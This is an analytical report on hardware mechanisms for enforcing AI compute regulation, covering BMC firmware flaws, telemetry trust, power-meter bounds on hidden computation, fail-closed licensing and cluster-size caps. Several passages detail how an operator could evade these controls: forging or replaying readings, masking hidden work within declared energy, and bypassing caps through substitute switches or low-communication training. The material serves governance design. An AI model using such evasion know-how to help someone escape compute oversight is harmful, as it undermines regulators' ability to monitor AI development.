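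NVIDIA's researchers found a flaw in how Supermicro's BMCs validated firmware updates. The validation relied on unverified information in the uploaded file, so an altered file could pass. Supermicro released a patch in January 2025. In *Broken Trust*, an analysis for the security firm Binarly, Ivanov (2025) bypassed that patch on one motherboard and found a similar flaw in the different validation code of another. Supermicro fixed both problems, but Ivanov (2026) bypassed those fixes too in *Have you patched?*. These were all demonstrations by researchers, and for one of the flaws from September 2025, MITRE's *Supermicro BMC firmware update validation bypass* (2025) recorded no known exploitation but "total" technical impact.

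| Disclosure | Class of flaw | Access needed | Fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA's study of AMI firmware | Exposed credentials, unsafe interfaces, memory errors | Some before login, some after | AMI patched the flaws; NVIDIA gives no dates |
| AMI login flaw, March 2025 | Authentication bypass | Remote access, no login | AMI patch on the day of disclosure; server makers' updates came afterwards |
| Supermicro, January 2025 | Faulty validation of firmware | BMC administrator | Patch the same month, which Ivanov defeated |
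| Supermicro, September 2025 | Improper verification of a signature, in two validation methods | BMC administrator | Patches for both, which Ivanov defeated |
| Supermicro, January 2026 | Incomplete fixes of the September flaws | BMC administrator | Patches the same month, which Ivanov found effective |

Supermicro needed more than a year and three rounds of patches to fix the flaws completely. Ivanov was still concerned that Supermicro had not changed its signing key, so old releases still carried valid signatures and only the new checks prevented anyone from reinstalling them. He also noted that on one of the two motherboards, those checks ran in the BMC's ordinary operating system, where someone with full control of the BMC might bypass them. An ordinary customer might accept that weakness, but it matters more when the suspected attacker owns the server. Ivanov tested motherboards, not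 eight-GPU servers, so his results do not show how many AI servers had the flaws.

### Refused, detected or unnoticed

The BMC may refuse to run altered firmware. An OpenTitan chip does not boot if a signature check fails, and Engel's BMC should fall back to a backup copy of the firmware. Refusal works even if nobody is watching, so it is useful against an operator who no longer minds being detected.

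The BMC may instead run the altered firmware and leave evidence. Under Engel's option for changing keys, the BMC runs the operator's own firmware but uses a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security chip that stores records and signs reports of them, to record which key approved it. Caliptra likewise includes the owner's key in its attestation. The evidence helps only if a verifier requests it and can act on it. Hillier and Zhang envisage a verifier that admits devices with volatile keys to service only after confirming their keys and firmware. A cloud company can do that with its own servers, but a regulator would need comparable power over the accelerators.

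Altered firmware may also run unnoticed. According to its documentation, one of Ivanov's Supermicro boards had a root of trust for the BMC, but it ran his altered kernel because the start-up check covered only the bootloader. An attestation report that measured only the bootloader would have looked normal. Attacks on running firmware are even harder to notice, because secure boot checks stored code at start-up, and an attacker who takes over a program later can leave that code unchanged. NVIDIA's exploit of the login code attacked a running program, so even flawless signature checks would not have prevented it.

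### The operator's own security

Data-centre operators have good reasons, unrelated to evading rules, to want control of BMC firmware. An intruder who controls the BMC can change how the server starts and reach its main operating system, and NVIDIA warns that such intrusions are often difficult or even impossible to detect. Hillier and Zhang therefore begin with the owner's need for strong assurance that a device runs only firmware the owner has explicitly authorised.

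Operators also want to resell and repair servers. CHIPS Alliance argues that permanently burned keys tie a machine to one owner, so usable hardware may end up as waste. A customer without signing authority also has to wait for the manufacturer to fix a flaw. Supermicro's fixes kept failing for a year, and its customers could not have signed a better patch themselves in that time.

Giving a regulator sole control of the firmware would leave the operator worse off. The operator would have to run code it could neither refuse nor repair, in a component that can take over the server. A flaw in that code, or a hostile update, would threaten every machine that ran it. Few operators would accept this willingly, and a state would have even more reason to object if a rival controlled the firmware.

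The objection is much weaker against joint control. If the BMC accepts only firmware signed by both the operator and the regulator, the operator can refuse an update it distrusts, and the regulator can refuse one that omits the licence check. The operator could inspect the source code before signing. Caliptra already uses two signatures for its own firmware. Palmer and colleagues describe devices in which the manufacturer's permanent keys control part of the firmware and the customer's keys control the rest. They also explain how to require several signatures for critical commands, which might suit states that do not trust each other. IBM's 4767 cryptographic coprocessor, another of their examples, lets multiple authorities program and update one device.

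Joint control slows urgent security fixes, because either party can delay one. An operator can also keep an old release by refusing to sign the new one. Even without that veto, someone with physical access can "trivially nullify" update mechanisms, as CHIPS Alliance concedes. A regulator could respond by issuing licences only to BMCs with recent firmware, but this would put pressure on the operator only if the accelerators stopped when a licence expired.

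### Secure firmware and an unbound accelerator

If the BMC's secure boot has no flaws and every key is safe, the BMC will run only firmware that contains the licence check. But the accelerators can still run without a licence unless something makes them depend on the BMC's approval. If they keep computing while the BMC is down, an operator can bypass the check by damaging the firmware. The BMC will correctly reject it and not start, which has the same effect as unplugging the BMC.

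An accelerator can need help from a BMC at every start without checking which BMC provides it. CHIPS Alliance intends Caliptra, a root of trust built into a chip, for data-centre GPUs as well as BMCs. In one of Caliptra's two operating modes, the chip receives its firmware at start-up from another component on the board, typically one like a BMC. Caliptra verifies the signature on the firmware, but the start-up sequence does not verify the component that delivers it. A BMC without a licence check or a substitute board could therefore deliver the same signed files. To bind the accelerator to approved BMCs, a designer would have to add a secret that only those BMCs could supply.

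## Trusting the controller's readings and noticing its silence

A controller with sound firmware and well-guarded keys can still act on false readings, and its orders have no effect if they never arrive. For example, the control module that meters a licence by power draw relies on a reading that starts inside the GPU and passes through several components, and the operator owns nearly all of them.

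### The route of a power reading

*OCP GPU & Accelerator Management Interfaces*, a draft by Blocker, Bodner and colleagues at NVIDIA, Microsoft and Google, describes a common way for servers to manage accelerators, covering both single PCIe cards and baseboards with several GPUs. On a baseboard, a sensor built into the GPU takes the measurement and the GPU's firmware turns it into a number. The HMC, or its equivalent on another maker's baseboard, requests that number over the sideband. OpenBMC's source code contains separate requests for a GPU's present power draw and for its energy counter, which adds up consumption over time.

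These requests and answers travel over the Management Component Transport Protocol (MCTP). *MCTP and PLDM Enhacements for OCP Use Cases*, a presentation from DMTF, the industry body that maintains the protocol, compares MCTP's role inside a server to TCP/IP's role on the internet. MCTP can run over I2C or PCIe and carries both sensor readings and security messages.

The HMC passes the reading to the server's BMC. Blocker and colleagues assign frequent power and temperature data to the sideband, and most other monitoring to Redfish, a standard web-based management interface. Software elsewhere in the data centre can then collect the reading from the BMC, as NVIDIA describes for its DGX servers. A regulator would need one more connection, which the operator would have to provide.

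| Hop | What carries the reading | Protection for the reading |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor to GPU firmware | Circuits in the GPU module | Unauthenticated; nobody outside can check the measurement |
| GPU to HMC | Sensor message on the sideband | Unauthenticated unless the manufacturer adds protection that the draft does not require |
| HMC to BMC | Sensor message or Redfish | Unauthenticated on the sideband; Redfish logins identify whoever asks, not the sensor |
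| BMC to the operator's software | Redfish on the management network | Logins and usually encryption, but the operator administers both |
| Operator's software to the regulator | Any connection the two agree on | Unauthenticated unless they arrange for signatures |

The same draft's strict rules about identity make the gaps on the sideband easy to overlook. The draft requires each accelerator to support attestation through SPDM, the standard hardware components use to authenticate each other, but the required commands and capabilities do not include a protected session for sensor readings. A controller could therefore confirm that it is connected to a genuine GPU with approved firmware, and a minute later accept a power reading from any device that can send messages on the same wires.

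### False, old and missing readings

Someone who controls one of these hops can change a reading or invent one. They can also replay a genuine reading from another time, for example by passing off a reading from a quiet night as the afternoon's. Or they can selectively omit the readings that would have revealed the forbidden job, in which case every reading that arrives is still genuine and current.

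Each method has a cryptographic remedy. If the GPU signs its readings with a private key, any later change makes the signature invalid. A fresh random number (a nonce) in each request lets the controller detect replayed answers, as in attestation. If the GPU also numbers its readings, a controller that receives 5,001, 5,002 and 5,004 can detect that 5,003 is missing, but can't recover its contents.

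The GPU has to sign the readings itself. If the baseboard management controller (BMC) signs them instead, the signature protects a reading only after it reaches the BMC. If someone alters the reading on the sideband before then, the regulator will get a false reading with a valid signature.

The energy counter is a simpler defence against omissions. A GPU that draws a steady 700 watts adds 0.7 kilowatt-hours to its counter in an hour, whether the controller reads it every second or only at the beginning and end. But the total is useful only if nobody can reset it unnoticed, and *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* warns that a privileged host can reset, forge or suppress a GPU's counters. A designer would therefore want the GPU to sign the total together with a count of its restarts.

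A signature proves who sent a reading, but not that the reading is accurate. In *Part-time Power Measurements*, Yang and Adámek (2023) tested more than 70 NVIDIA GPUs and found that the sensors in the A100 and H100 sample power only 25% of the time. The reading misses whatever the GPU draws during the other 75%. A GPU that drew 100 watts whenever the sensor was sampling and 700 watts otherwise would average 550 watts but report 100. Yang and Adámek were studying measurement error, not cheating, and an operator might find it hard to synchronize a large job with the sensor, but signing the readings would not fill in what the sensor missed.

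According to *PowerSensor3* (2025), which presents an external measuring tool, manufacturers' interfaces to these sensors typically return averages, although NVIDIA added instantaneous readings in a May 2023 driver update. Sampling is also slow, so researchers have had to extend their test programs' running time by several orders of magnitude to collect enough readings, and a regulator can't ask an evader to do the same.

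### Measuring power from outside the chip

A meter on the power feed avoids every hop in the table. Petrie and Aarne think power use is hard to falsify without physical changes, and recommend combining independent sources so that an attacker has to falsify all of them. It is less clear how much a regulator can learn from power alone.

*Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) calculates how much hidden computation an operator could run without a power meter revealing it. The paper makes two assumptions in the verifier's favour. The first is that the meter can be trusted, meaning that nobody can forge its readings and its random errors average out to zero. In practice the meter would need a tamper-evident housing. The second is that the declared computation really ran, which the verifier would have to establish by other means. The operator controls everything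 else, including the workload, the GPU's clock speed and its idle states.

Their model of power draw is

P = rF + P₀

where F is the number of operations per second, r is the energy each one uses, and P₀ is overhead such as idle power and cooling. The operator can change r. Operations on shorter numbers use less energy, and so do lower voltages and data that cause fewer transistors to switch. On an A100, the average cost ranged from 0.786 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) per operation for 8-bit zeros to 19.5 for deliberately expensive 32-bit numbers. The same amount of electricity can therefore pay for very different amounts of computation.

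Kimpson and colleagues express the uncertainty as a ratio, β. It is the largest amount of hidden computation consistent with the meter's readings, divided by the amount the machine could do in the same period at full speed in the declared number format. A β of 0 means there could be no hidden work, and a β of 1 means there could be as much as an extra machine could do. β can exceed 1 because the hidden work may use a faster format than the declared work.

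The headline case assumes that the verifier has confirmed that the declared work used 16-bit numbers. Each declared operation took between 1.10 and 2.19 picojoules, depending on the data. The verifier doesn't know which data the operator used, so it has to accept an energy total consistent with the data that needs the most energy. The operator can choose the data that needs the least and use the difference for hidden work. A hidden 8-bit operation took as little as 0.51 picojoules, so the energy saved on one declared operation is enough for about 2.14 hidden ones. Uncertainty of 41.2 watts about the overhead adds another 0.26 to β.

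Hidden work also needs time on the GPU. If h is the share of the machine's capacity that the declared work uses, the rest of the time is 1 − h, and the A100's published peak speed is twice as high for 8-bit numbers as for 16-bit ones. β is therefore the smaller of an energy limit and a time limit:

- energy: 2.14h + 0.26
- time: 2(1 − h)

Declaring more work gives the operator more cover for hidden operations but leaves less time to run them. The operator does best at h = 0.42, where both limits give 1.16. In this worst case, the meter cannot exclude hidden operations equal to 116% of the machine's capacity in the declared format.

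That figure deliberately favors the cheater. It combines the least demanding declared work, the lowest overhead and the least demanding hidden work, though a real schedule may not achieve all three at once. It also uses published peak speeds. With the speeds the researchers measured, it falls to 0.91.

To measure how much work an operator could hide in practice, Kimpson and colleagues built a matched-energy schedule on a second A100. The honest run performed a fixed amount of declared work on data that takes a lot of energy to process, then idled until ten seconds had passed. The cheating run performed the same declared operations on data that takes less energy and used the savings for hidden 8-bit work. The meter test accepted the cheating run if its energy stayed below the honest average plus three standard deviations. The largest hidden load that passed was 0.41 of the machine's capacity,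 with declared work at 21.6%. The worst case for this kind of verifier therefore lies between 0.41 and 1.16.

A verifier with more information can reduce the bound. In the table, each row keeps the conditions of the rows above it.

| Added condition | Worst-case β | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Verifier confirms the declared number format | 1.16 | A separate check that the work ran as declared |
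| Verifier observes clock speed and use of memory | Not calculated | No method is ready to deploy |
| Verifier repeats the declared work on its own hardware | 0.34 | An assumed difference of 0.05 picojoules per operation between the two sets of hardware |
| Hidden work costs at least as much as two tested AI workloads | 0.071 | A minimum of 2.53 picojoules per hidden operation |
| GPU has work loaded throughout the period | 0.059 | A narrower range for the overhead |

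The clock-speed condition is the main obstacle to the lower figures. If the operator can choose the clock speed unobserved, repeating the declared work leaves β at about 1. Kimpson and colleagues suggest that an antenna beside the rack might detect the clock, but they did not test one.

The restriction on hidden work is more reasonable than the worst case suggests. The 0.51-picojoule operations in that case multiplied zeros, which achieves nothing. To get a more realistic figure, the researchers ran two configurations of a transformer block, the repeating unit of a language model, using trained weights and real text. Each operation then used about five times as much energy, so the same spare energy could power about a fifth as many operations. They don't claim that all useful computation needs at least this much energy per operation.

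The results come from one GPU model, and the researchers could not lock its clock speed. They read energy from the A100's own counter, which they trusted as a laboratory instrument, instead of an external meter. An external meter would also measure power conversion and cooling losses, which would increase the uncertainty. The researchers give no formula for a whole data centre. If a β of 0.059 applied across 8,000 GPUs, it would leave room for as much computation as 472 of them could do.

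A power meter is thus a poor way to measure how much of a computation licence has been used, because the operator can fit very different amounts of work into the same energy. It is much better for detecting a false claim that a GPU is idle. With no declared work to mask hidden work, the energy formula leaves only the 0.26 from overhead, or about 0.05 if the hidden work uses as much energy as the tested transformer blocks.

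### Timing the accelerator's answers

A controller can also send the accelerator a small job and time the answer. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance*, published in February 2026, examines whether this could reveal GPU use when the verifier trusts neither the host nor the GPU. Each job contains fresh random data, so the operator cannot prepare the answer in advance. A GPU that is busy with other work responds late.

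Three of the study's four tests measure competition for the GPU's circuits. The first searches through many possible inputs to a hash function, the second runs a chain of calculations that must be done in order, and the third multiplies large matrices on the tensor cores, the circuits that do most of the computation in AI models. The first two ran on a T4, an older and smaller NVIDIA GPU, and the third on an H100. In each test, a language model running at the same time delayed the answers, and larger models generally caused longer delays. Response times for the search varied widely even without competition, so a verifier would need many samples. The chain of calculations was more predictable.

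The fourth test checks whether the GPU's memory is free. The verifier fills 60 gigabytes of an H100's memory with random data. At unpredictable moments, up to two minutes apart, it sends a new random number, and the GPU must calculate an answer that depends on both that number and the stored data. If the operator has moved the data to the host's memory to make room for a model, the GPU has to fetch it over the slower PCIe connection. Across 550 measurements, this clearly slowed the answers, adding more than 350 milliseconds. When the researchers ran a 72-billion-parameter language model, it pushed part of the data out of the GPU's memory and the answers came late.

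The memory test used little extra power and barely slowed a legitimate model, whereas the other three tests ran continuously, used more power and slowed the model more. But the memory test takes up 60 gigabytes, three-quarters of the memory on a standard H100, and few customers would give that up permanently. It is better suited to accelerators that an operator has declared idle or has agreed to use only for small models. The test could still miss a forbidden job that fits in the remaining memory.

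The study describes its tests as statistical indicators, not proof that a particular computation ran. It gives no rates of false alarms or missed violations, and no formal thresholds for deciding when an answer is late. The tests are also a problem for binding, because the small rounding differences proposed for identifying the GPU model do not distinguish one H100 from another. An operator could let a spare H100 answer while the governed one works. The study accepts this possibility, but a regulator who needs to know about a particular accelerator cannot accept it.

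### A working controller on an isolated network

Even accurate readings must reach the regulator to be useful. Operators commonly put management controllers on a separate network with little or no connection to the internet, and the BMC flaws of 2025 show why this is sensible. An operator therefore has a legitimate reason to block the connection that a regulator needs.

In that situation the controller may still be working correctly, reading the sensors and signing and numbering its reports, but nobody outside receives them. If it keeps the reports, the regulator can collect them later and learn what happened while none were arriving. That may deter a covert adversary, but it does not stop an overt one.

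The isolation also blocks messages in the other direction. A regulator could in principle cap a server's power remotely through the BMC interface that NVIDIA documents, but an operator who expects such an order can disconnect the management cable first. A licence that expires unless the operator renews it is safer. Petrie and Aarne describe accelerator firmware that would need occasional authorisation from the manufacturer or a regulator to keep running. A lost connection would prevent renewal, so the accelerator would stop even if no order reached it.

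This is a fail-closed design, so a broken router or an error at the regulator's end could stop a data centre that has done nothing wrong. An attacker could cause the same stoppage deliberately by blocking the renewal messages, and a rival state might suspect the regulator of planning a deliberate shutdown. A fail-open design avoids these stoppages but lets the operator remove the control by disconnecting a cable. Most practical designs would fall between the two and allow silence for a fixed time.

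### How much silence to tolerate

The computation that could run unsupervised is the number of GPUs multiplied by the hours the controller is allowed to stay silent. For 1,000 servers with eight GPUs each, a 72-hour limit allows 8,000 × 72 = 576,000 unsupervised GPU-hours, while a one-hour limit allows 8,000.

For scale, Kimpson and colleagues cite a former US executive order that required developers to report models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The figures in the table are for A100s running at their published 16-bit peak of 312 trillion operations per second, which real training does not reach.

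| Tolerated silence | Unsupervised GPU-hours | Share of 10²⁶ operations |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 8,000 | 0.009% |
| 24 hours | 192,000 | 0.2% |
| 72 hours | 576,000 | 0.65% |

One 72-hour silence would not be enough to train a model of that size, but an operator could reconnect briefly every three days, renew its permission and disconnect again. About 155 such silences, or 15 months of computing, would reach the threshold. H100s are roughly three times as fast and would need about five months. A regulator should therefore limit the total silence per year as well as the length of each gap. For example, an allowance of 100 hours a year would cap the cluster's unsupervised use at 800,000 GPU-hours.

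With a very short limit, ordinary faults would cause large losses of computing time. A network connection that works 99.9% of the time is down for almost nine hours a year. If all of that came in one outage, a one-hour limit would stop the cluster for nearly eight hours and lose about 62,000 GPU-hours, while a 72-hour limit would not stop it at all. A limit of a minute or two would be impractical even on a perfect network, because a BMC may be unavailable for longer than that while it restarts after a firmware update.

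Faults in single servers may be a greater nuisance than failures of the whole network. If each server's management connection failed for more than an hour once every five years, a cluster of 1,000 servers would have 200 such failures a year, or about four a week. Under a one-hour limit, each failure would stop eight GPUs and could interrupt a training job running across the whole cluster, although the job could restart from its last saved state.

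But a single silent server is also much less dangerous, because its eight GPUs can do only 576 GPU-hours of work in 72 hours. A regulator could set a one-hour limit for normal operation. If a technician reported a failed connection, the regulator could issue a signed 72-hour permit for that server alone. The technician would have to load the permit on site, and the regulator could refuse to issue one if too many servers reported faults at once. Backup connections would make such permits less common.

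Any limit also needs a reliable clock, which Petrie and Aarne include among their design requirements. If an operator can stop or reset the clock, an hour's permission can last indefinitely. The clock's location also matters. A BMC that runs the timer can correctly detect that permission has expired, but its order to reduce power has to reach the GPUs over the sideband. If the operator has cut that connection as well, the GPUs will keep computing unless they run their own timer and stop when the controller fails to renew it.

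## Binding a limit on cluster size when the switch can be replaced

A BMC can limit a job only by getting an order to the GPUs. A network switch can limit a large job directly, by refusing to forward the data that passes through it. A cap on how many accelerators can work together would prevent the largest training runs without restricting small users. *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2024), an earlier report on flexHEG, suggests such a cap as a minimal rule, under which accelerators in small enough clusters would be exempt from all other restrictions.

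A managed switch, meaning one that an administrator can configure, could divide its ports into groups of 64 GPUs and forward data only within a group. A NIC could do the same with a list of permitted addresses. But O'Gara and colleagues point out that NICs and switches receive information only about the devices directly connected to them. Ten switches that each serve 64 GPUs could therefore belong to one 640-GPU cluster without any of them detecting it. NVIDIA's management software shows operators much more of the cluster, but it is unclear whether a regulator could rely on it without also giving operators easy ways to tamper with it. The regulator would probably have to assign the groups centrally and load a signed list into every switch.

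If the accelerators accept any compatible fabric, the operator can replace the governed switch with an ordinary one. The list in the governed switch then has no effect, even if it is perfect.

### Which links have substitutes

How easily an operator can replace the switch depends on the link. NVLink, used inside a server or rack, needs NVIDIA's own switches. The NICs connect to a back-end network, which Petrie and Aarne describe as either InfiniBand or Ethernet. A separate front-end network, with its own switches, connects the servers to storage and the internet.

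| Link | What it joins | Substitutes for the switch |
|---|---|---|
| NVLink on an HGX baseboard | 8 GPUs in one server | None from another maker; the switch chips are part of the baseboard |
| NVLink in an NVL72 rack | 72 GPUs in one rack | None from another maker |
| Back-end network | Servers or racks in a cluster | Many for Ethernet; few for InfiniBand, where NVIDIA is the main supplier |
| Front-end network | Servers, storage and the internet | Many |

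NVIDIA could build a cap on cluster size into its NVLink switches, and an operator could not avoid it by buying a competitor's switch. But that cap would apply only inside the rack. The larger cluster depends on the back-end network, where substitutes are easiest to find. Amazon's use of its own NICs in NVL72 racks is good evidence that the GPUs do not require NVIDIA's NICs.

An evader may not need to buy a switch, because the front-end network already connects the same servers. O'Gara and colleagues note that data can also reach other accelerators through the PCIe connection and the host processor. They expect this route to slow training, and suggest that adding delay to PCIe might further deter its use.

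### What a slower network costs

The penalty for using a slower network is easiest to calculate for data-parallel training, in which copies of a model train on different examples. After each step, the copies must combine their gradients, the numbers used to adjust the model's parameters. A model with 70 billion parameters has 140 gigabytes of gradients if each takes two bytes.

A common way to combine them is the ring all-reduce. Each of N GPUs sends data to the next one in a ring and divides its gradients into N pieces. In the first N − 1 transfers, the GPUs pass pieces around and add their own values, until each GPU holds one finished piece. In another N − 1 transfers they pass the finished pieces around until every GPU has all of them. Each transfer carries 1/N of the data, so

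time ≈ 2(N − 1)/N × data ÷ bandwidth

With many GPUs the first factor is almost 2, and each GPU sends about 280 gigabytes. At 50 gigabytes a second per GPU, this takes about 5.6 seconds. At 3.125 gigabytes a second, the speed of a 25-gigabit Ethernet link, it takes about 90 seconds.

The formula assumes that every link runs at full speed and that messages arrive without delay. It also assumes that all the traffic uses the slow network and that the GPUs do no other work during the exchange. The last two assumptions exaggerate the penalty. Eight GPUs in a server can first add their gradients over NVLink, so each NIC handles only an eighth of the total. The exchange between servers then takes 0.7 seconds on the fast network and 11.2 seconds on the slow one. Training software can also start sending some gradients while the GPUs are still calculating others.

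Suppose the calculations in each step take ten seconds. The table gives the length of a whole step, excluding the short time spent on NVLink transfers.

| Method | 50 GB/s per GPU | 3.125 GB/s per GPU | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| One ring; GPUs wait for the exchange | 15.6 s | 99.6 s | 6.4 times |
| Servers add gradients first; GPUs wait | 10.7 s | 21.2 s | 2.0 times |
| Servers add gradients first; exchange overlaps fully with calculation | 10.0 s | 11.2 s | 1.1 times |

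The bottom row is a best case, because the last gradients are ready only at the end of the calculations. Training would slow down more for a model split across several servers, since its parts also exchange data within each step. Still, a network one-sixteenth as fast might only double the cost of a run, and an operator who badly wanted the model might pay that.

### Training with little communication

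Other training methods synchronise much less often. In Google's DiLoCo, several groups of accelerators called learners each hold a full copy of the model. Each learner trains on its own for H steps, then sends the change in its parameters. A second optimiser applies the average change to the shared model. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), from Google DeepMind and Google Research, explains that this divides total communication by H but leaves the peak unchanged, because the learners still send everything at once. Streaming DiLoCo, a 2025 version, reduces the peak by synchronising different parts of the model at different steps, and lets training continue while the data is in transit.

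Researchers have since tried to overlap the whole exchange with computation. *LACCO* (Kopyshevskiy, Thérien and colleagues, 2026) summarises the earlier attempts. *Streaming DiLoCo* reported negligible harm when an exchange overlapped with up to five training steps. Two other methods from 2025 allowed a complete overlap, but one applied out-of-date updates and the other let the copies drift apart. *LACCO* avoids both problems by alternating between two sets of parameters, and it achieved a lower error than either method. However, its tests used models of no more than 0.5 billion parameters and no more than 16 workers.

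Google's 2026 method is more worrying for a cap. Its learners never wait for one another. Once enough learners have reported, a central program combines their updates and leaves out the late ones. The models performed about as well as those from ordinary data-parallel training, on both text and images. Google designed the method to keep training through hardware failures. In a simulation of 2.4 million chips that each failed once a year on average, 16 learners kept the cluster doing useful work 86% of the time, against 40% for a conventional system that could drop failed chips and continue. The physical experiments used only about a thousand chips. Even so, the reliability gain gives developers a reason to adopt such methods whether or not anyone limits their clusters, and evaders could then use well-tested software.

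A rough calculation shows how strict a bandwidth cap would have to be to slow training spread across several clusters. Assume that each learner is a separate size-capped cluster, or pod, and that the pods train the same 70-billion-parameter model at ten seconds a step and synchronise every 100 steps. Each pod then has 1,000 seconds to send about 280 gigabytes, so the entire pod needs only 0.28 gigabytes a second, less than a tenth of the capacity of one 25-gigabit link. To make each exchange take ten times as long as the training between exchanges, a regulator would have to limit the pod to 28 megabytes a second. If the pods could synchronise every 500 steps without harming the model, the limit would fall to 5.6 megabytes a second, and an honest user would need about seven hours to download a 140-gigabyte model.

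Petrie and colleagues suggest applying the limit to average traffic over several days, so that honest users could move data quickly at the start and end of a job while sustained traffic stayed slow. This averaged limit would not help a regulator much if training methods came to need only occasional bursts of traffic.

Limiting pod size also offers some protection, because each learner must hold a complete copy of the model. A common training setup uses about 16 bytes per parameter, including optimiser state. A model with 70 billion parameters would therefore need 1,120 gigabytes, enough to fill 14 H100s with 80 gigabytes each. An eight-GPU pod is too small for this unless the operator compresses the optimiser state or moves some of it to slower memory, but a 1,000-GPU pod has ample room.

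Petrie and colleagues also warn about mixture-of-experts models, which send each input to a few of many specialised networks. They argue that the experts exchange little data, so an operator could train each in a separate pod. This is plausible if each expert is a complete model, but less so for a model like DeepSeek-V3, which Petrie and Aarne describe as choosing experts again at every layer. Separating those experts would require constant traffic between pods.

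O'Gara and colleagues expect decentralised training to weaken cluster limits and workload reports more than it would weaken licences or location checks. It has probably begun to weaken cluster limits already. A cap that only forces an operator onto an ordinary network is now too loose to hold back a skilled developer. A cap of a few tens of megabytes a second would still be a serious obstacle, but the regulator would have to keep reviewing it.

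### The fixed set

A cap on cluster size also has to work if the operator replaces the switch. In 2024 Kulp and colleagues at RAND proposed the "fixed set", in which each accelerator exchanges data at high speed only with a predetermined group. Because the accelerators enforce the limit, the operator gains nothing by installing an ordinary switch. O'Gara and colleagues describe pods whose chips use a hardware root of trust to check for altered firmware or extra members, and stop working if they find either.

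They also describe an adjustable cap on the number of partners with which each chip can exchange data. Each chip would have a cryptographic identity and check the identity of any other chip before exchanging data with it. Only a trusted party such as a regulator could raise the cap. But a cap on partners doesn't limit cluster size, because in a ring all-reduce each GPU needs only two neighbours, however large the ring. A cap of eight partners per chip would permit a ring of 10,000, so the chips would have to count every chip in the cluster.

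In the version Petrie and colleagues describe, a chip communicates with others only at very low bandwidth by default. When a user asks for a cluster, the chips confirm that they all have the same list of members and that their combined speed is below a threshold. Traffic outside the group stays slow, except for backups that only the same cluster can decrypt. A regulator could also lift the limits for an approved workload, such as running a model known to be safe.

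Petrie and colleagues suggest setting the threshold low enough that nobody could feasibly complete a run of regulated size by combining many exempt clusters. A pod of 1,000 H100s, each performing about 10¹⁵ operations a second at its published 16-bit peak, would need more than three years for 10²⁶ operations. Ten pods working together with no loss of speed would need less than four months. The right threshold therefore depends on how much the slow links between pods reduce their combined output, and the new training methods change that. Better algorithms also reduce the computation needed for a given capability, so Petrie and colleagues recommend a conservative threshold. But setting it below the size of cluster that anyone could build from ungoverned chips would achieve little.

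Repairs are difficult when the set of chips is fixed. Petrie and Aarne cite Meta's training of Llama 3 on 16,000 H100s, which had 466 interruptions in 54 days, or eight to nine a day. Hardware problems caused most of the unexpected ones. At the same rate per GPU, a 1,000-GPU pod would have an interruption about every other day. Many would not require a new chip, but some would. O'Gara and colleagues leave open how to replace a broken chip without giving an evader a way to add an extra one.

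They also identify an easier attack than defeating every accelerator, in which a few compromised devices carry averaged gradients between pods that are supposed to be separate. In the earlier example, one unrestricted link of 50 gigabytes a second could send a whole pod's 280 gigabytes in 5.6 seconds. For a pod of 1,000 GPUs, the operator might have to compromise only one device, whereas evading a licence on every chip would take 1,000 successful attacks.

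The fixed set gives up much of the speed advantage of off-chip enforcement because it needs new firmware in the accelerator and perhaps new circuits. CNAS's *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024) proposes a security module on the chip that would block it from operating without valid firmware and, where required, a current licence. CNAS estimates that leading firms would need 18 months to four years to provide adequate hardware security. Such a module could stop a chip that left its fixed set, which a switch cannot do once the chip no longer uses it.

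### Using a network card as an interlock

Petrie and Aarne propose checking traffic without relying on the accelerator's internal operation. Data and instructions can enter or leave a protected enclosure only through their interlock. A guarantee processor reads this traffic and controls the keys that encrypt it. Designers could put the interlock in the accelerator's die or memory, but a modified NIC would be easier to retrofit. Amazon's Nitro system already uses NICs as a security boundary around customers' virtual machines.

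In a DGX H100, however, data can reach a GPU without passing through a NIC, over the GPU's links to the host processors and the other seven GPUs. A designer could solve this by enclosing the whole server and requiring every data connection that leaves it to pass through a checking NIC. The front-end network connection would need one too, or gradients could leave through it.

The NICs would then establish a cluster in seven steps:

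1. The operator declares which devices will send data to which others, giving each device's unique ID.
2. The guarantee processor at each device uses this map to list the devices to which it must send data.
3. It obtains their public keys. In one version it asks an outside authority, which returns the keys with a certificate of approval and can set limits on bandwidth or time. In the other it looks them up in a local table.
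4. It generates a random session key and loads it into the circuit that encrypts outgoing data.
5. It encrypts the session key with each approved recipient's public key and sends it to them.
6. The recipients decrypt the session key and can check that they have approval to communicate with the sender.
7. They load the approved keys into the circuits that decrypt incoming data.

The cap takes effect in the third step. An authority that receives every request can refuse to approve a cluster that is too large. With local tables, the guarantee processors would have to agree on the membership and count it themselves, as in the fixed set. Either way, an ordinary switch carries the encrypted data as well as a governed one, and somebody who taps the cable cannot read it. The exception is a switch that adds up gradients on their way through the network, which needs its own guarantee processor because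 it has to decrypt them first.

Each sender uses one session key for all its recipients, which saves work when it sends the same data to many of them. But a single compromised recipient could use that key to read the sender's traffic or forge messages from the sender. Petrie and Aarne suggest that senders occasionally use their private keys to sign a summary of what they have sent, which would expose forgeries but not eavesdropping.

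### Checking the cost of encryption

Petrie and Aarne estimate the cost of encrypting an H100's traffic with AES-GCM, a standard method that both hides data and reveals changes to it. They assume about 75 operations per byte: 50 for encryption and 25 for authentication. They divide the total by the H100's peak speed of 1.98 × 10¹⁵ operations a second on 8-bit numbers:

share of computing power = bytes per second × 75 ÷ (1.98 × 10¹⁵)

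| Traffic | Bandwidth | Operations per second | Calculated share | Their rounded figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NVLink | 900 GB/s | 6.75 × 10¹³ | 3.4% | 3% |
| Memory | 3,000 GB/s | 2.25 × 10¹⁴ | 11.4% | 11% |
| PCIe | 128 GB/s | 9.6 × 10¹² | 0.48% | 0.5% |

The three results are correct, but the printed formula for PCIe mistakenly repeats the memory bandwidth of 3,000 gigabytes a second, which would give 11%. The H100's PCIe bandwidth of 128 gigabytes a second gives the stated 0.5%.

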